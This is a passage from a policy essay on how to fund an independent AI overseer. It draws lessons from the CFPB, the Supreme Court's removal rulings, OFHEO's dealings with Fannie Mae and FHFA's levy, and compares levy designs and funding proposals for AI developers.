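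Other regulators with their own funding have also shrunk since 2025, although the CFPB might be a special case because few agencies have such determined enemies.

That February, Trump signed an executive order that brought independent agencies under closer White House control. It required the Office of Management and Budget to review their spending for consistency with the president's priorities. Where the law allowed, the office could also adjust their apportionments to stop them from spending on particular activities. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

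Apportionment does little to constrain the best-protected agencies, since Congress has exempted the funds of the CFPB and the OCC from it. The agencies' own leaders cut staff, so the White House did not need apportionment to do so. In spring 2025 the FDIC planned to cut about 1,250 jobs, roughly a fifth of its workforce, and the OCC offered employees incentives to leave. Taxpayers saved no money from this because banks fund both agencies.

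The FDIC's target is close to the 18 percent of employees that the SEC lost in fiscal year 2025, although the SEC's budget depends on a yearly vote. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the FDIC's is a plan and the SEC's counts everyone who left, but nothing in them suggests that the FDIC's own income protected its staff.

In 2025 the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, planned to cut staff across the system by about 10 percent over a couple of years. Michelle Bowman, whom Trump had chosen as vice chair for supervision, planned to cut the Board's supervision division by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. The Fed pays its bank supervisors and the economists who advise on interest rates from the same earnings. The plans differed because the people in charge had different attitudes, and an AI overseer would have more in common with the supervisors.

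The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies, shows how politicians can influence a private, industry-funded body. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, but the SEC must approve its budget and can dismiss its board members. For 2026 the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and roughly halved the chair's pay. It also appointed a new chair.

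The SEC could cut the PCAOB's budget without a vote in Congress, though there may be good reasons for a smaller PCAOB, whose board members had been among the best-paid regulators in the country. A FINRA-style AI body would face the same risk if its federal supervisor had to approve its spending. FINRA itself is safer from such cuts because the SEC reviews its fees but doesn't vote on its yearly budget.

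### Who can dismiss the head?

Congress gave the CFPB's director a five-year term and let the president end it early only for serious failings. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020, so although the bureau's funding was still secure, Trump could replace the director in 2025 without giving a reason.

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* has put most other regulators in the same position. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission without accusing them of inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, the only grounds the law allowed. On June 29, 2026, the court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president. The FTC exercises this power when it writes binding rules, investigates and penalises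 companies, and sues them in court. The ruling overturned what was left of a 1935 decision that had protected such commissioners.

The dissenting justices warned that the president could now dismiss the heads of many other agencies without cause. Their examples included the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (DLA Piper, 2026). Reactor owners pay fees to the commission, but those fees do not protect its members from dismissal.

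An AI overseer that could write rules, fine developers or block a release would clearly fall under the ruling. One that only tested models and published the results might not, because the court did not decide whether the ruling covers offices that only investigate and inform. Congress may therefore have to choose between an overseer with a protected head and one with power over developers.

The court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day, by five votes to four. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations about her mortgages. The court left her in office because Trump had not given her a proper chance to answer. It also upheld the law that lets a president remove governors only for cause. It reasoned that the Federal Reserve continues a tradition of independent central banking that goes back to the First Bank of the United States in 1791.

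The majority mentioned the Federal Reserve's freedom to set its own budget as one sign of its distance from ordinary politics. It then relied partly on that distance to conclude that a president needs a substantial cause for removal, so financial autonomy helped Cook a little. But the CFPB is also funded from the Federal Reserve's earnings, and its director has no such protection because the agency lacks the Federal Reserve's history and role in monetary policy.

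A footnote in *Cook* makes it risky for Congress to put the AI overseer inside the Federal Reserve to share its protection. The court upheld the Federal Reserve with its existing powers and added that it was not suggesting Congress could give it new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) treats this as a ban, which goes further than the court's words. It also highlights Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question, in her dissent, about whether all of the Federal Reserve's present regulatory powers are close enough to monetary policy. If bank supervision is in doubt, it would be difficult to defend in court a new power to inspect AI models.

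### The Federal Reserve's building

A budget that nobody outside an agency votes on can give politicians a reason to attack the agency. The Federal Reserve has been renovating two old office buildings in Washington, and the estimated cost rose from $1.9 billion to about $2.5 billion. In July 2025 Vought accused Powell of running an extravagant project and misleading the Senate about it. Powell replied that there was more asbestos and worse soil contamination than expected, and that materials had become more expensive. He asked the Federal Reserve's inspector general to review the project.

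Later that month Trump toured the site and told Powell in front of reporters that the cost had reached $3.1 billion. Powell pointed out that this figure included a third building, which the Federal Reserve had finished years earlier. In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Federal Reserve with grand jury subpoenas and threatened a criminal indictment over his testimony about the project. He called this action a pretext for putting pressure on interest rates.

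Trump had been demanding lower interest rates long before he turned his attention to the renovation, so the renovation probably didn't cause the conflict. But it gave Powell's critics a way to allege misconduct, which a dispute about interest rates could not. The law lets a president remove a governor only for cause, so any questionable spending is useful to an opponent. If an appropriations committee had approved the renovation, Powell could have cited its vote in his defense.

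An AI overseer would have many expenses that look bad in a headline, such as salaries far above the normal government scale or a large contract with a cloud computing company that also develops AI models. It could protect itself by publishing its budget before the year begins and letting GAO audit it. This would give critics more to complain about at first, but make it harder for them to allege later that somebody hid the cost.

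### What the bureau's own money achieved

Supporters of self-funding can still argue that it delayed congressional cuts to the CFPB for years. The bureau opened in July 2011, and House Republicans spent years trying to put it under annual appropriations. The House passed a bill to do this in 2017, but the Senate never did. Congress did not lower the cap on the bureau's funding until July 2025, and even then Senate rules prevented it from cutting the cap to zero. Between those dates, an agency funded by annual appropriations would have needed Congress to approve its budget fourteen times.

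The bureau had also recovered from a milder version of this. In January 2018 another acting director, Mick Mulvaney, requested no money from the Federal Reserve and ran the bureau on its $177 million reserve. He later resumed the requests. After the presidency changed hands in 2021, a new director could expand the bureau's work without waiting for Congress.

The bureau's reserve again provided time in 2025. It was enough to last through the year after Vought's first refusal, so the union, the non-profit groups and the states could go to court before the money ran out. The $200 million reserve suggested earlier for an AI overseer would serve the same purpose.

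Precise wording in the funding law helped the bureau in court. Under that law, the Federal Reserve "shall transfer" what the director finds reasonably necessary, which gave judges a duty to enforce. Jackson's order also relied on specific tasks that Congress had assigned to the bureau, such as running a free telephone line for complaints and employing an ombudsman for student loans. A judge could similarly enforce a law that required an AI overseer to test every model above a certain threshold and publish the results within 60 days, but would find it much harder to enforce a general duty to look for serious dangers.

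Someone also has to bring the case, and American courts usually require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own. The CFPB's plaintiffs could describe services they would lose, but people at risk from an untested AI model may not know they are at risk. The overseer's employees and the states might be the only realistic plaintiffs, so it would help if the law gave the states something definite to lose, such as a right to receive the test results.

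### How to tell which reading is right

Four agencies that Trump confronted in 2025 had different combinations of money and job protection.

| Agency | Main source of money | Legal protection for its leaders in early 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Reserve | Its own earnings | Removal only for cause | Trump tried to dismiss a governor, but she stayed in office |
| CFPB | The Federal Reserve's earnings | None | Its leaders nearly closed it; courts ordered them to request money |
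| FTC | Yearly appropriations and merger filing fees | Removal only for cause | Trump dismissed two commissioners, and the Supreme Court upheld this |
| USAID, the foreign aid agency | Yearly appropriations | None | The administration closed it as a separate agency by July 2025 |

The best evidence for self-funding comes from comparing the CFPB with USAID. The same administration set out to close both in the same few weeks, and neither had a head protected from dismissal, but only the CFPB, which is funded outside the annual budget, survived. The CFPB also had an early injunction and many duties fixed by law, and lenders as well as consumers rely on some of its rules, so this one comparison can't show how much its funding contributed to its survival.

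A better comparison would use agencies that the administration wanted to shrink by similar amounts. The FDIC and the OCC set their own budgets, while Congress sets those of the SEC and the CFTC, and the president can now replace the heads of all four. Researchers could count each agency's examiners, inspections and penalties for every quarter from 2024 onwards. If these counts fell as fast and as far at the FDIC and the OCC as at the other two, setting their own budgets gave them little protection from the president. The early staffing figures point that way, but inspections matter more than headcount because an agency can lose support staff and still examine as many firms.

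To test whether self-funding keeps Congress out, which that comparison would not show, researchers could repeat Weingast and Moran's study of the FTC with these agencies. If the OCC's cases followed its committee's preferences less closely than the SEC's did, self-funding would have reduced Congress's influence, which is the main thing its supporters promise.

The next president who favours strict regulation will provide another test. A new CFPB director could ask for the full amount under the cap in the first week, while the new heads of the SEC and the CFTC would have to wait for Congress. If the bureau rebuilt its staff a year or two sooner than those agencies did, an AI overseer would have a good reason to want its own income even if that income couldn't protect it from a hostile president. The advantage would be smaller if the bureau had already lost its experienced examiners, because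 it takes years to train new ones.

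## Can a handful of AI developers pay without gaining a hold?

Very few companies would pay a levy on AI developers, perhaps five to ten. The closest precedent is the American regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from lenders and either keep them or guarantee them for investors. Private shareholders owned both companies, but Congress had created them, and many investors assumed the government would rescue them.

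### A regulator with two payers

In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to examine Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and check that they held enough capital. The companies paid its whole budget, divided according to their assets, but OFHEO could bill them only for the amount Congress appropriated each year. As with the SEC, Congress could cut the budget even though doing so saved taxpayers nothing.

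OFHEO, part of the federal housing department (HUD), had about $15 million a year in the mid-1990s, according to HUD's *Congressional Justifications for 1998 Budget Estimates*. By 2001 it had $22 million and 105 staff to oversee $2.6 trillion of mortgages, or about $8 for every million dollars of loans. In its budget request for 2003, OFHEO told Congress that the $22 million was $3.8 million less than it had asked for. It had therefore delayed a computer system for its examiners, although the companies' use of derivatives had grown more than twentyfold since 1993.

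Fannie Mae's lobbyists worked to keep its regulator, OFHEO, poorly funded and subject to a yearly vote in Congress, according to OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006), which draws on company emails and sworn interviews. A January 2000 memo to the chief executive, Franklin Raines, listed "keeping OFHEO in the appropriations process" among its requests. The report also says that senior managers wanted OFHEO to depend so heavily on Fannie Mae for information and expertise that the company would in effect regulate itself. The fee that funded OFHEO is unlikely to have worried them, since Raines alone received more than $90 million in pay over six years.

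In its 2003 budget, the Bush administration proposed letting OFHEO set its own charges, as bank regulators do. But its own housing secretary told legislators that OFHEO should stay in the appropriations process, according to Inside Mortgage Finance. Congress kept voting on OFHEO's funding each year.

In 2003 OFHEO began a special examination of Fannie Mae. The Senate voted an extra $7.5 million for OFHEO's accounting investigations but reserved 60 percent of the agency's total budget for licensed auditors and their support, National Mortgage News reported. The final law required OFHEO to spend at least 60 percent on examinations and safety, a rule that Fannie Mae's staff had helped write. OFHEO obeyed the rule, but in June 2004 HUD's inspector general began investigating whether it had. That autumn Fannie Mae's lobbyists tried to add a clause to the next spending bill that would withhold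 $10 million until OFHEO had a new director.

The lobbying did not stop the examination, which found that Fannie Mae had overstated its income and capital by an estimated $10.6 billion. This account comes from OFHEO, which was describing an opponent and had its own reasons to escape the yearly vote. But the head of Fannie Mae's lobbying department corroborated part of it, admitting under oath that the company had generated a congressional request for another investigation of OFHEO.

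The yearly budget vote caused trouble even when nobody was trying to punish the agency. In fiscal year 2007 a stopgap law froze OFHEO's budget at $60 million, and its director warned of a possible $7.5 million shortfall, according to National Mortgage News. OFHEO was bringing expensive cases against former executives of both companies at the time. Congress eventually added $6.1 million for those cases.

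### What the 2008 law changed

In July 2008 Congress replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which also supervises the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of lenders to other banks. The new funding law, the U.S. Code's *§ 4516. Funding*, lets the director charge the companies enough to cover the agency's reasonable costs, without a vote in Congress. It also deals with several of OFHEO's problems:

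- If enforcement against one company costs more than expected, the director can bill that company for the difference immediately.
- The agency can keep a working capital fund. It returns whatever the fund doesn't need and credits other unspent money to the next year's bills.
- The White House budget office receives the agency's financial plans but can't veto them or apportion the money.
- GAO audits the accounts every year.

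Fannie Mae's lobbyists had used annual spending bills to influence OFHEO, but its successor, FHFA, no longer needs such a bill to get its funding. FHFA's budget has also grown to several times OFHEO's, although it has more to do.

But the new arrangement has never faced the kind of opponent OFHEO had. In September 2008, less than six weeks after the law passed, FHFA took control of both companies because of their mortgage losses. The Treasury put in about $190 billion to keep them solvent, and FHFA ordered them to stop all lobbying. They were still under its control in 2025, so we don't know whether powerful payers would find another way to weaken their regulator.

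OFHEO's small budget cannot explain the collapse by itself. The 1992 law also gave OFHEO weak powers, so more examiners might only have documented the risks more thoroughly.

The 2008 law did not keep politics out of the agency either. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the president could dismiss FHFA's director at will. In 2025 Bill Pulte, President Trump's choice for director, became chairman of both companies' boards while regulating them. Pulte also made the mortgage allegations that Trump cited when he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve. Secure funding throughout this period did not limit how FHFA's director used the job.

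### If the largest payer leaves

Suppose an AI overseer's budget has grown to $500 million a year, and five developers of different sizes pay for it. The table shows how their bills change if the largest, A, leaves and the other four have to cover the same budget.

| Developer | Share of the levy | Yearly bill | Bill after A leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 35% | $175m | None |
| B | 30% | $150m | $231m |
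| C | 20% | $100m | $154m |
| D | 10% | $50m | $77m |
| E | 5% | $25m | $38m |

If the levy were a fixed rate instead, the four bills would stay the same and the overseer would lose $175 million, or 35 percent of its income. In general, when a payer with share s leaves:

loss of income at a fixed rate = s

rise in the other bills when they split a set budget = s / (1 − s)

If A left, the others' bills would rise by 0.35 / 0.65, or about 54 percent. If one of 40 equal payers left, the others' bills would rise by less than 3 percent. If one of two equal payers left, the other's bill would double.

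A set budget protects the overseer's income when developer A leaves, but it gives developers B to E good reason to ask for a smaller overseer, or to support whatever concession might bring A back. A fixed rate avoids that problem, but the overseer would have to dismiss about a third of its staff.

Mergers have a similar effect without reducing anyone's income. One way to measure the payers' concentration is to square each one's share of the levy, add the squares and divide one by the total. By this measure, the five developers are equivalent to about 3.8 equal payers. If A and B merged, the new company would pay 65 percent of the levy, and the number would fall to 2.1, close to OFHEO's position.

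### How many developers would pay?

New York's RAISE Act offers a way to estimate how many developers would pay. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the act, a developer pays if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each have hundreds of times that revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic are comfortably above the threshold, and so is Elon Musk's xAI, if only because it merged with the social network X in 2025.

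The computing test is harder for outsiders to apply because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. Perhaps five to eight American companies meet it, and a few Chinese ones could bring the total to about ten.

New York's first bills to AI developers will probably be small. In September the state announced the first full-time hire for the office that will run the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Developers must start registering on January 1, 2027. If the office cost $10 million a year and seven developers split the cost equally, each would pay about $1.4 million a year.

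The developers could easily afford even the much larger bills in the example. Koivula and Tlaie put the leading AI companies' yearly capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025). Developer A's $175 million would be about 0.9 percent of the lower figure and less than 0.2 percent of the higher one. In 2024, OpenAI spent an average of $175 million on computing power every nine days.

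The same payment is over a third of the overseer's budget, so it matters far more to the overseer than to A. This difference could give a large developer a hold. A could gain or lose $175 million without much noticing, but the overseer's managers would have to consider that money whenever they planned their hiring.

A delayed release would cost Developer A far more than the bill. If it earns $100 million a day and expects its new model to raise that by 10 percent, a 30-day delay would cost it $300 million in revenue.

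### Threats to leave

A developer can't escape a levy just by refusing to pay if the law makes payment a condition of doing business. Under the RAISE Act, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share.

The ban on operating should make developers pay, provided the state is willing to enforce it. The fines are a weaker deterrent. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failing to file. A developer that doesn't pay also owes "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean the original debt or a second payment of the same size.

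A developer could threaten to leave the market. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Such a threat would be even less believable against the United States as a whole, where most leading developers have their staff and many of their customers. It would be more believable against a single state or a small country.

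Holding back one product is easier. In 2024 Meta kept a new version of its Llama model out of the EU because it considered the rules unpredictable. A developer that does this may also reduce its bill if the levy depends on local revenue. If the levy depends on worldwide revenue or spending, the bill stays the same as long as the developer does any covered business in the jurisdiction.

A levy is harder to collect on open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that let anyone with suitable computers run the model, and may earn nothing from them directly. New York's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, so a Chinese developer could owe a share if New Yorkers downloaded a large enough model and the developer's corporate group had enough revenue. Alibaba would find the bill hard to ignore because its shares trade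 in New York, but a private company with no assets in America could refuse to pay.

The overseer would still need to test that company's model. If it spent a tenth of its budget on models whose developers didn't pay, A would be contributing $17.5 million a year toward testing its competitors' models. A would have a fair complaint, but paying for those tests with public money, as suggested earlier, would resolve it.

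### What should the levy measure?

The RAISE Act requires developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the office's costs, but the section that creates the charge doesn't specify what the shares should be in proportion to. The choice could change a developer's bill many times over. Take three imaginary companies that have to share a $500 million budget:

- a conglomerate with $300 billion of revenue, $20 billion of it from AI, which spends $24 billion a year on AI development and uses half of the three companies' computing power;
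- a specialist with $30 billion of revenue, all from AI, which spends $20 billion on development and uses 30 percent of the computing power;
- a newcomer with $1 billion of revenue, all from AI, which spends $6 billion on development and uses 20 percent of the computing power.

| Base | Conglomerate | Specialist | Newcomer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All revenue | $453m | $45m | $2m |
| AI revenue | $196m | $294m | $10m |
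| Computing power | $250m | $150m | $100m |
| Development spending | $240m | $200m | $60m |

A levy on total revenue makes the conglomerate pay 91 percent of the budget, so an overseer that wants to avoid depending on one company should not use this base. A levy on AI revenue spreads the cost better, but the conglomerate could shrink its bill by including AI free in other products, and the overseer would face the same arguments as Ofcom about how to divide mixed revenue.

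A levy based on computing power would charge a newcomer for training a powerful model before it had many customers. However, the overseer would have to verify technical records instead of audited accounts. The law would also have to settle whose computing counts. New York counts the original training run and a developer's later changes to an existing model, so a company that heavily modified somebody else's open-weight model might be treated as a frontier developer. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the state replaced a definition of "large" developers based on computing with the $500 million revenue test. The state kept the 10^26 computing threshold for frontier models.

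Development spending seems the best of the four. It covers researchers as well as chips, rises before a new model reaches customers, and usually leaves invoices and payroll records that an auditor can check. It would have to include rented computing power. Koivula and Tlaie suggest charging a share of capital expenditure, but a specialist developer that rents its chips from a cloud company may have little, because the cloud company records the purchase.

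Averaging each developer's spending over three years would stop one unusually expensive training run from changing everybody's share. It would also make it harder for a developer to lower its bill by moving spending from one year to the next. The law should count spending across the whole corporate group, or a developer could lower its bill by putting its research in a separate company.

### Which safeguards would have helped OFHEO?

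A budget floor in OFHEO's founding law would probably not have stopped the $10 million clause, because a later spending act can override an earlier law. Floors are more useful where the overseer collects a levy without a yearly vote, because opponents would have to change the levy law openly. They also limit how far a hostile director can cut what developers are charged. The floor should be a percentage of the developers' combined spending, because a fixed dollar amount would fall behind rising costs, as the income from an endowment would.

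A multi-year settlement would have helped more. The special examination of Fannie Mae ran from 2003 to 2006, during which Congress voted on three of OFHEO's budgets. A five-year settlement could have covered the whole examination. But OFHEO's budget tripled between 2001 and 2008, to $66 million (OFHEO, 2008), so a settlement made in 2001 would have left it badly short of money once the accounting scandals broke. FHFA's power to send an extra bill solves this problem. Under a multi-year settlement, AI developers would also concentrate their lobbying on the year of renewal, as drug companies can with the FDA's fees.

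If the treasury collected the levy, examiners would not handle the developers' payments, and the treasury would have to deal with any unpaid bills. The law would have to require the treasury to pay the overseer a set amount whether or not it had collected the money. This would remove any reason for examiners to please a large payer, but it would let the government of the day delay the overseer's funding. Congress seems to have worried more about such delays when it designed FHFA, because it declared that the agency's assessments are not government funds and exempted them from apportionment.

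A reserve fund would reduce the damage if a large payer left. Suppose A leaves, and the law lets the overseer raise the other four developers' bills by no more than 15 percent a year. Their combined payments would rise from $325 million to $374 million, $430 million and $494 million over the next three years. The overseer would need about $202 million from its reserve to keep spending $500 million a year. The $200 million fund suggested earlier would almost cover this, and the remaining developers would have three years to adjust. OFHEO could have used a smaller reserve to pay its lawyers in 2007.

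A cap on any one payer's share would make the overseer less dependent on a dominant developer, but it works badly with only five payers. If nobody can pay more than 25 percent, A and B each save money and the others have to make up the difference. C then reaches the cap too, so the two smallest developers, D and E, pay two-thirds more. D's bill rises from $50 million to $83 million, and E's from $25 million to $42 million.

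Taxpayers could cover the difference instead. A and B would pay $125 million each, the other three bills would stay the same, and the public would contribute $75 million. That is a reasonable use of public money, though it would put 15 percent of the budget back under a yearly vote unless the legislature made the contribution permanent.

Outside audits help the overseer answer accusations of waste, but Fannie Mae used investigations against its overseer, OFHEO. Legislators asked HUD's inspector general to investigate OFHEO four times between 2002 and 2004, and Fannie Mae's lobbyists were involved in at least two of those requests. In its 2006 report, OFHEO says Fannie Mae got the fourth investigation's confidential findings posted on a congressional website for one hour, long enough to copy them and send them to analysts and others. A yearly GAO audit, as FHFA has, is safer because its timing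 doesn't depend on what the overseer has just found. Congress could still order further investigations, but a recent audit would make it easier to see which ones were unnecessary.

### Mixing industry and public money

Two recent proposals try to use the industry's money while keeping developers away from the decisions that matter most. In July 2026, after Demis Hassabis proposed a FINRA for AI, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). It recommends dividing the work into three parts:

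1. Neutral, non-industry money would pay for writing the standards that define a safe and properly tested model.
2. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks.
3. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. The article suggests pairing RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

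Developers would also make multi-year commitments that link their funding with access to their models, including models they use only internally, "so that neither can be quietly withdrawn".

Keeping industry money away from the standards makes sense, and should be affordable because writing standards costs far less than running large tests. Letting developers fund shared tools is riskier. If the tools can't detect a particular kind of deception, independent evaluators who all use them will miss it. Developers may also learn the tools' weaknesses by helping to build them. The public evaluators would need enough money to design their own secret tests, and the article leaves open who would pay for their work.

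Tying money to access makes sense if a developer might otherwise keep paying while withdrawing its models from inspection. But under a voluntary agreement, a developer could end both by leaving. In the example, if the largest developer left, the overseer would lose $175 million and access to that developer's models on the same day.

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a simpler plan in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, in July 2025. Developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, much as a central pool paid the auditors in Gujarat. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and assessors would have to rotate between companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the first money, and philanthropists could add to it.

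They suggest that each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By their figures, a leading company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Five companies that each spent $40 billion would together contribute $100 million, enough for the smaller overseer described earlier. Raising $500 million at the same rate would require companies with combined capital spending of $1 trillion.

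The fund would stop a developer from replacing an assessor it disliked, but as described it relies on companies choosing to contribute. Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from TÜV, the German inspection organisations. These began when more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865. An association with that many members can withstand a dispute with one of them more easily than a fund with five contributors can.

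The table compares both proposals with a plain appropriation and a plain levy on FHFA's terms.

| Design | Who pays? | Who sets the amount? | Who can cut it, and how fast? | Who checks the spending, and who keeps any surplus? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain appropriation | Taxpayers | The legislature, yearly | The legislature, at the next vote; the White House can slow spending sooner | The legislature and its auditors; unspent money normally stays with the treasury |
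| Plain levy | Developers | The overseer | The legislature, by a new law; the overseer's own head, at the next bill | GAO, yearly; surplus lowers the next bills, apart from a reserve |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Non-industry funders for standards, developers for shared tools; open for evaluations | Each group of funders, with multi-year commitments from developers | Developers, when their commitments end; other funders, depending on their terms | Left open |
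| Koivula and Tlaie | Developers, possibly with philanthropists | A formula, such as 0.05% of capital spending | Any developer, by ceasing to contribute | An independent non-profit runs the fund; surplus left open |

The two proposals would work better if a compulsory levy backed them. Suppose $75 million of the overseer's $500 million budget were public money for writing standards and testing models whose developers don't pay. The levy would raise the other $425 million, which the overseer would use to pay evaluators it chose itself. If Congress withheld its contribution, the overseer could continue testing most models against the existing standards. A developer could not stop paying the levy unless it ceased operating.

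New York already requires a developer to pay its share and file a disclosure statement before it operates a frontier model in the state, but the statement contains little more than names, addresses and owners. A stronger law could also require the developer to give examiners access to its models before it operates. The developer would then need the overseer's permission to operate, and that would outweigh the overseer's need for its money.
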